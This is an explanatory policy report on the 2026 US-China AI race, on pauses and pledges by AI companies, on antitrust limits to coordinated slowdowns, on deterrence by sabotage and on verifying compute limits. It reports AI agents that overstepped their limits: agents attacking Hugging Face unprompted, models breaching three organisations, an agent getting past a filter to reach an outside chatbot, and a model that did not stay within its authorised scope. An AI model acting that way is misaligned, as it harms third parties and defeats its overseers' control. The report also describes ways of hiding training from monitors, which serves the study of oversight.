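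Countries can also share research deliberately, since none wants a rival to lose control of a powerful AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If shared methods halved the cost of precautions for both sides, the same lead would give twice the Δ. At an enmity of 0.4, a lead that previously gave Δ = 0.2 would then give Δ = 0.4, which is enough for complete safety. Stafford and colleagues' warning still applies, because a modest improvement might encourage states to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back.

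Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Each side keeps to it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is within a certain range. Chip controls could therefore help or hinder such a bargain, depending on how far behind they left China.

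### Whether China is racing

Race models assume that the players are already competing for the same prize. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this describes the United States and China. They say China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and point out that a government intent on racing would hardly have approved selling Nvidia's H200 chips to its rival.

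American leaders do describe a race. Trump has written that whoever wins AI wins, and his government's AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also treats a race between the leading AI powers as real and expects it to intensify as AGI gets closer. Rendall and colleagues think some people in the American technology industry believe in the race, while others may exaggerate the threat from China to avoid regulation or win support.

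Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the word for a country whose AI policy is driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI first. Chinese companies compete with American ones, and Beijing wants a domestic chip industry, but neither fact proves that this goal drives its policy. Beijing's decision to keep out hundreds of thousands of H200s suggests that it doesn't, since a government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have let them in.

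Some of the evidence against a race has weakened since 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited open-weight models as a sign that countries were not racing, but some Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed. In June 2026 the United States briefly cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models. Secret state projects would be hard to detect from outside, so the lack of public evidence of them is only moderately reassuring.

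A mistaken belief in a race could be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. For example, if enmity and the leader's true lead are both 0.4, the leader could be completely safe. But if it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 25% and run an unnecessary 75% risk of disaster. Its haste could also convince the other country that it has to race.

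The first atomic bomb is a partial precedent. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, though later calculations showed that it could not. The United States continued partly because it feared a German bomb. By the first test, in July 1945, Germany had already surrendered and had not come close to building one.

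## Attempts by AI companies to slow down together

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter promising that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The *OpenAI Charter* gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race late in the technology's development that left no time for precautions.

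OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause. It alone judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and it has strong commercial reasons to decide that no rival is. The promise works best when one project is clearly ahead. If three projects are close together and one joins another, the third is still competing.

A company that would slow down only if its rivals did faces the same prisoner's dilemma as a country in a race. It would lose customers, staff and influence if it slowed down alone, and it cannot see what its rivals are training.

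### Anthropic's change of policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This central pledge did not depend on what rivals did. The policy required certain safeguards for each level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

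Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's new promise to delay has two conditions. The company must have, or be about to have, a "highly capable" model, which it roughly defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. It must also have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant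 lead".

Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained catastrophic risk, while its own safeguards are worse. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic concedes it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

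There is some disagreement about how much changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. A commenter objects that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start if it had meant one. The objection is fair, since most readers would have taken the old pledge as unconditional, but the pledge was never a strong guarantee because Anthropic could rewrite it.

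### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, they claimed that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to "pace" it is a good response. They asked the US government to create that option through international coordination. The letter did not commit any company to slowing down.

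That month both leading developers had trouble with their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

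OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. The table combines their accounts, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic), with later announcements and press reports. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success.

| Company | Date in 2026 | What it stopped or delayed | When the pause ends |
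|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and its largest planned run of this kind | After two weeks for the first; 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic | August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | After several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI | September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | When it is confident in additional safeguards |
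| OpenAI | September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date reported |
| Anthropic | November | Pretraining of its next model | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Anthropic | November | General release of new frontier models | When it is better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI's August pause covered part of its training and did not stop its products. The company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, on 3 September, six days after restarting the large training run.

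The September pause was broader, though it did not cover OpenAI's less capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. It is unclear whether OpenAI had resumed the paused training by early December, because the company left the decision to end the pause to its own judgement.

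OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI probably lost sales and some of its lead by shelving it, but releasing an agent that ignores its limits could have done the company more harm. The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a seemingly safe model to give its rivals a reason to slow down too.

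### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do far more damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over large numbers of computers across the internet.

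Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are good enough to study, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
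2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Amodei does not want to stop training. He favours checkpoints, at which a model that reaches a set level of capability must show certain safety properties before its developer can take it further or deploy it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

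His plan also depends on keeping China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. American companies could then use part of their lead to work on safety and still stay ahead. But the same restrictions make the third step harder, because China would be coordinating with a country that was trying to hold it back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

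Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators access on similar terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's first concern, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

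Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown outright. Alberto reports that Altman responded by suggesting that Trump could win a Nobel Peace Prize.

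### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms, under which each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
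- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

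The accord does not limit the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Signing probably required little change from the companies, because the main developers already tested their models and several used outside evaluators. It is easy to check whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee, but much harder to check how good its controls are. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so one company's clean report may mean less than another's.

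### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic carried out Amodei's first step within about a month. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. Amodei had already explained why the company's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, were not enough: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

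Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can insist on narrow redactions. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

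Other evaluators have less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. A level of access between SecureBio's and METR's would let evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge.

Shortly before that, Reuters had found that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's source said Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. It is less clear how far OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes what the companies have done but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access they promised.

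Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank does not choose them, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR can damage Anthropic's reputation but cannot order it to stop a training run.

Still, this is the most useful of the voluntary measures for companies that would slow down only if others did. METR does not need to know a model's architecture to see whether a large training run has started or whether researchers are using a new model. If a trusted evaluator had the same access at OpenAI and Google, each company could learn whether the others were keeping a promise without seeing their secrets. Because METR has full access only at Anthropic, only Anthropic's promises can be checked this way.

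### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for legislation and listing steps Anthropic had taken alone. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones, except in safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

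Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival and roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese companies.

The financial cost is harder to judge. Anthropic can probably use some of its chips to serve customers while pretraining waits, since it was short of computing power earlier in the year. Its engineers used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Investors did not seem alarmed, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

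Google did not slow its releases. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI had shelved its October release, so Google may have won some of OpenAI's customers. But Google must have been developing these models for some time, so their release does not show that it sped up because others had paused.

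Anyone can verify the release pause by checking whether Anthropic has put out a new model. The six-week training delay is harder to verify because outsiders did not know when Anthropic had planned to start, so they cannot tell whether it waited deliberately or was running late. METR's staff may be able to tell.

The 14-day wait has drawn the sharpest criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that once AI can build its own successors, Claude will need six more generations to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants Congress to require, would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

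The true delay would be shorter, because research continues during the wait. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, a team that used no AI for 14 days would fall only about a week behind, and Anthropic would fall behind by less because it can still use its older models. The wait would matter more if new models sped up research much more than old ones. If AI made research ten times as fast, two weeks without any AI would set a team back nearly 13 days. The rule is therefore weak now and would become stronger in the situation Amodei fears, provided that companies still followed it when it put them further behind.

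Anthropic's conditional policy did not oblige it to take any of these steps, and no rival had promised to match them. Anthropic was willing to give up a small part of its lead without a deal, but kept the right to change its mind. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Competition law

Rivals that agree to slow down may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because each company can then keep selling its old product at a good price without worrying that a rival will release a better one. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers could make this complaint.

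An agreement between AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe its customers three times their losses.

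Each AI company is still free to delay its own models, publish its safety research and copy a rival's precautions. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is fairly safe because it limits nobody's output. Common testing standards are usually acceptable too, unless companies use them to shut out competitors. A promise to wait if a named rival also waits is riskier, since officials could treat it as an invitation to collude. This may be one reason companies publish policies about what they would do in certain situations instead of negotiating with one another.

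In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett describe a scheme for AI developers to pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause related work. They all resume only after analysing the danger and taking adequate precautions. The scheme could be based on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or legislation. Alaga and Schuett think it is promising but name competition law as a major obstacle.

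Amodei suggests that governments could host the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A narrow exemption might let companies discuss dangerous test results and waiting periods, but not prices, customers or product plans. The five principles for legislation that he set out in November would make such exemptions mostly unnecessary, because companies that obey the same law do not need to make a deal. Under these principles, a regulator could stop a company from training or deploying a model if the model's safety had not kept up with its capabilities. He gave no figures for the thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency. Congress would have to pass such a law, and Trump has shown no wish to slow AI down.

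### Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that when rules are designed for companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies get to write the rules and then shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who would have the power to stop it. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is reasonable, since Amodei published his first essay while the company was preparing to sell shares.

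Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier developers and exempt smaller ones. He opposes using a federal law to prevent states from going further, and wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably have asked for the opposite. The exemption would not help a start-up that reached the frontier, but by then it would need so many scarce chips that compliance would be a minor expense.

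Which company benefits depends on what the rules limit. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rival, and a law makes it pause for three months when it reaches a capability threshold. The rival has not reached the threshold, so it keeps working, and the gap shrinks to three months. If the rival must later take the same pause, the gap returns to six months. If the rival can use the leader's published safety work to shorten its pause, it keeps part of the time it gained.

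Fixed costs, such as lawyers or a permanent team of evaluators, favour large companies, which can spread them over more revenue. An agreement negotiated only among today's leading companies would be worse for newcomers, who would have no say in the standards. The White House accord is a little like this, since its six signatories plan to write best practices together. A public agency could reduce the risk to newcomers by setting the thresholds itself and publishing its reasons, but it would need staff who understand the technology, and many of those people work for the companies it would regulate.

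## Proposals for the United States and China to limit AI development

If American companies alone slowed down, Chinese developers could catch up, and an agreement between the two governments would do little if neither could check that the other was complying. Two kinds of proposal address this problem. In the first, each government would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give the other dominance. In the second, both would accept a limit on large training runs and let inspectors verify it. Both kinds rely on frontier AI needing huge numbers of chips, which are made in a few factories and housed in large data centers.

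### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government should fear a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Each government would therefore rather disable a rival's project than wait for it to succeed. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

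Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation in which a government would begin with espionage and then move to covert sabotage. A bribed or blackmailed employee could tamper with the training data, or hackers could quietly disrupt the training so that the finished model performed poorly. Their precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. The government would next turn to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

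"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are hard to protect. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

### What deterrence needs

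To sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project, a government must detect it before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy, since an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But deterrence may require very reliable detection. Suppose a government would gain 10 from dominance but lose 1 if its rival found and disabled its project, which would happen with probability q. The expected value of racing is then 10(1 − q) − q, which stays positive until q reaches 91%. If the government would lose 10 instead of 1, a 50% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. A less reliable threat therefore has to be more severe, which makes it harder to keep a conflict small.

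Both sides also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They want governments to spare data centres that only serve consumers, but the same chips can also run AI research. Companies are also automating research gradually. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI had nearly doubled the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models. There is no obvious point between a doubling and a tenfold increase at which a rival should attack.

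The third condition is limited retaliation, which requires the victim to believe that the attacker wants to stop one AI project and is not starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The last idea follows the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

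### Objections to sabotage

Covert sabotage deters only if the victim knows about it. Training can fail for ordinary reasons, as DeepSeek's apparently did in mid-2025. Hendrycks and colleagues think such failures help an attacker hide sabotage, but a developer that blames bad luck will start again from a saved copy of its model. A government that wrongly suspects sabotage may also retaliate for an accident. Rogue AI agents could cause the same mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese data centre instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack.

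Better security could also make the standoff more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from terrorists while remaining vulnerable to sabotage by other governments. This would be difficult because many defences work against both.

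Secret attacks can also mislead governments. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Hendrycks and colleagues list chip factories among the possible targets of covert sabotage, so the strategy could put further pressure on Taiwan.

Governments would probably try to sabotage a project they thought threatened their survival, so MAIM is plausible as a prediction. It is less convincing as a way to keep the peace for years, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend it to last for decades. They expect the threat of sabotage to make governments more willing to accept inspections.

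### Proposals for a limit on training

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a pause without verification would be ineffective, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Several draft treaties try to avoid this problem. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes a ban on AI systems that need more than an agreed amount of compute. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and provide for talks to set up an enforcement agency. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agreement between the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories. Chips would report their use directly to an international agency, which could lower the compute limit as algorithms improved.

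The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, proposes a very strict limit on training. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, took about three times the upper limit, and training xAI's Grok 4 took 500 times the limit. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they would let developers build more capable systems within the limit.

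To verify such a limit, an agency would have to count chips, register the clusters that contain them, inspect those clusters and check what they compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms that could help, on a scale from ready to use to speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret government projects may be further along.

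### Counting chips and registering clusters

Inspectors would start at the factories, where they could record each AI chip's serial number in a registry that tracked the chip until its destruction. Fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips below 14 nm in 2023. Ansari rates a registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Inspectors could also compare the number of finished accelerators with the dies and high-bandwidth memory that went into them. Customs data can already reveal some suspicious trade routes. Identifiers based on tiny physical differences between chips would be very hard to copy, but they still need research.

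Even an accurate count at the factory does not show where chips end up. TSMC made nearly 3 million dies that most likely went to Huawei through another customer. An agency would also have to trace the millions of chips already in use, and smugglers would be unlikely to report theirs.

Cloud companies can already tell how many chips each customer uses, because they need the figures for billing. Checking customers' identities is harder, since a customer can split its work between several companies. One calculation cited by Ansari shows that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations, each at the bottom of MIRI's monitored range.

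Cloud records do not cover companies that run their own chips. Electricity use and infrared images can reveal large undeclared data centres, but cannot by themselves distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Nobody has published an error rate for detecting training from power use.

Location checks could show whether a registered chip is still in the right country. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

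distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

A reply within 2 milliseconds means that the chip is within 300 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server there. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer than it is.

Ansari rates the software version of this check as near-term and cites an estimate that it would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that could support it. The check would help most against smuggling, but it would not reveal what a chip was computing. It would also fail if someone extracted a chip's secret key and used it on a device elsewhere. A chip that stopped replying might be broken, unplugged or stolen, so inspectors would still have to visit.

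### Inspecting clusters and checking their work

Physical inspection is ready to use. Inspectors can compare the chips in a data centre with the registry, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest monitoring the site between visits with cameras that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors do. But inspections require a lot of staff. The most demanding kind would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. It is not yet feasible, according to work cited by Ansari.

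Checking what the chips compute is much harder. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would first establish whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. In tests, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to disguise training. False alarms are also a problem. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software classified 95% of each kind of job correctly, it would find 95 of the training runs but also wrongly flag 495 other jobs.

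Three more precise methods still need research, according to Ansari:

- **Meters on the chip** would count operations. The H100 has counters already, but its makers designed them for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. A secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to reach enough chips.
- **Proof of training** would let inspectors check a developer's account of a run. The chips would save the model's parameters at intervals, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they led from one saved version to the next.
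- **Off-switches** would stop a chip, or slow it drastically, unless it regularly received a new digital licence.

Inspectors who use proof of training can examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 1% of a cluster's chips did undeclared work, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

An off-switch also raises a political problem, because few countries would let a foreign government disable their data centres. One proposal would require several governments to approve a licence jointly, but nobody has worked out the details. Ansari argues that this hardware does not have to be unbreakable. A government with a good laboratory could defeat the protection on individual chips, but it could not easily do this to thousands without leaving evidence that inspectors could find.

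### How many hidden chips would be enough

The earlier formula for training time also gives the number of chips needed for a prohibited run within a year:

N = C ÷ (speed × utilisation × time)

where C is the number of operations. As before, the table assumes H100s that achieve 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and run without long breakdowns. It also assumes that each draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking.

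| Size of the run (operations) | H100s needed for a year | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²², where MIRI's monitoring would start | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴, MIRI's limit | 80 | 110 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵, about the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶, about the size of Grok 4 | 40,000 | 56 megawatts |

Eighty H100s fit in ten ordinary servers, too few to stand out on a satellite image or an electricity bill. Missing them would also be a tiny error in any count of the world's chips. Even if inspectors could account for 99.9% of Nvidia's expected output in 2026, the missing 0.1% would equal about 23,000 H100s. In a year, those chips could do 290 times as many operations as MIRI would allow, or more than half as many as were used to train Grok 4.

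Counting chips would work better for enforcing a much higher limit. A training run ten times the size of Grok 4's would need 400,000 H100s and more than half a gigawatt of power, which would be very hard to hide. But a limit that high would permit models more capable than today's. Enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's would depend heavily on whistleblowers and interviews, and MIRI's draft provides for both.

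A hidden training run just above 10²⁴ operations would not be very dangerous today, since anyone can already download models trained with more compute. The danger would grow as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then three years from now ten H100s could do what takes 80 today. Developers can also distil a small model from a larger one, or adapt an existing model with less than 1% of the compute used to train it. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips, although restricting research is far harder than counting chips.

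### Why Chinese chipmaking weakens a limit

A count of AI chips is most reliable while nearly all of them depend on TSMC and a few memory makers. Huawei already makes hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips a year at SMIC, and it is building its own factories. China could sign an agreement and admit inspectors to these plants, but the inspectors would need to know about every plant for the count to be complete.

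The number of chips that a count could miss grows with production. If a count missed 0.1% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, the missing chips would be equivalent to 880 H100s, enough for 11 training runs a year at MIRI's limit. The low end of Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12 million H100 equivalents, and missing 0.1% of those would leave 12,000 uncounted.

Chinese chip factories would also make it easier for China to leave an agreement. As long as China needs foreign chips, the other members can respond to cheating by cutting off its supply. That threat would stop being effective once China could supply itself. China could also leave meters and off-switches out of its own chips, or build them in a way that other governments did not trust.

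Ansari estimates that the concentration of chipmaking will make hardware controls practical until between 2032 and 2036. The most useful mechanisms would take roughly six to eight years to develop and spread, so work that began in 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034. These rough dates leave little time to spare. Hardware controls could stop being practical sooner if developers can train models on scattered computers connected over the internet. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training.

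### How export controls help and hinder an agreement

American export controls have created some of what a treaty would need. BIS defines advanced chips, runs a licensing system and has experience tracing chips through other countries. The controls also slow Huawei and SMIC, which keeps chipmaking concentrated for longer. *Keep the Future Human* proposes similar restrictions on selling advanced chips to countries that stay out of a treaty, to encourage them to join.

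The United States could also offer to relax its controls in return for inspections. Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced, but he did not ask for inspections in return, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Such an offer might not be worth much to Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200 while it built up its own industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China later left the agreement, it would also keep any chips it had already received.

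Export controls make an agreement harder because they give China a strong reason to stop depending on foreign chips. Ansari describes a model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own innovation, while very loose ones let the rival evade them. Chinese officials may also see an American proposal for location checks or off-switches as another way to control China's computers. In 2025, they alleged that Nvidia's H20 chip had security flaws.

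After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States can hardly ask China to trust a shared limit while announcing that it intends to stay ahead. China might accept a limit that would stop both countries at the same level, but it has much less reason to accept one that would preserve the American lead, unless it fears losing control of AI more than falling behind.

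### The dialogue announced in September 2026

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. In September Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on regular talks about AI and an "incident line" for emergencies. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent wanted both sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who do not work for any government. Trump and Xi Jinping then confirmed the plan in Washington.

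*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese governments' published accounts of their AI talks, which are very similar. Both say the countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promises it "in November 2026".

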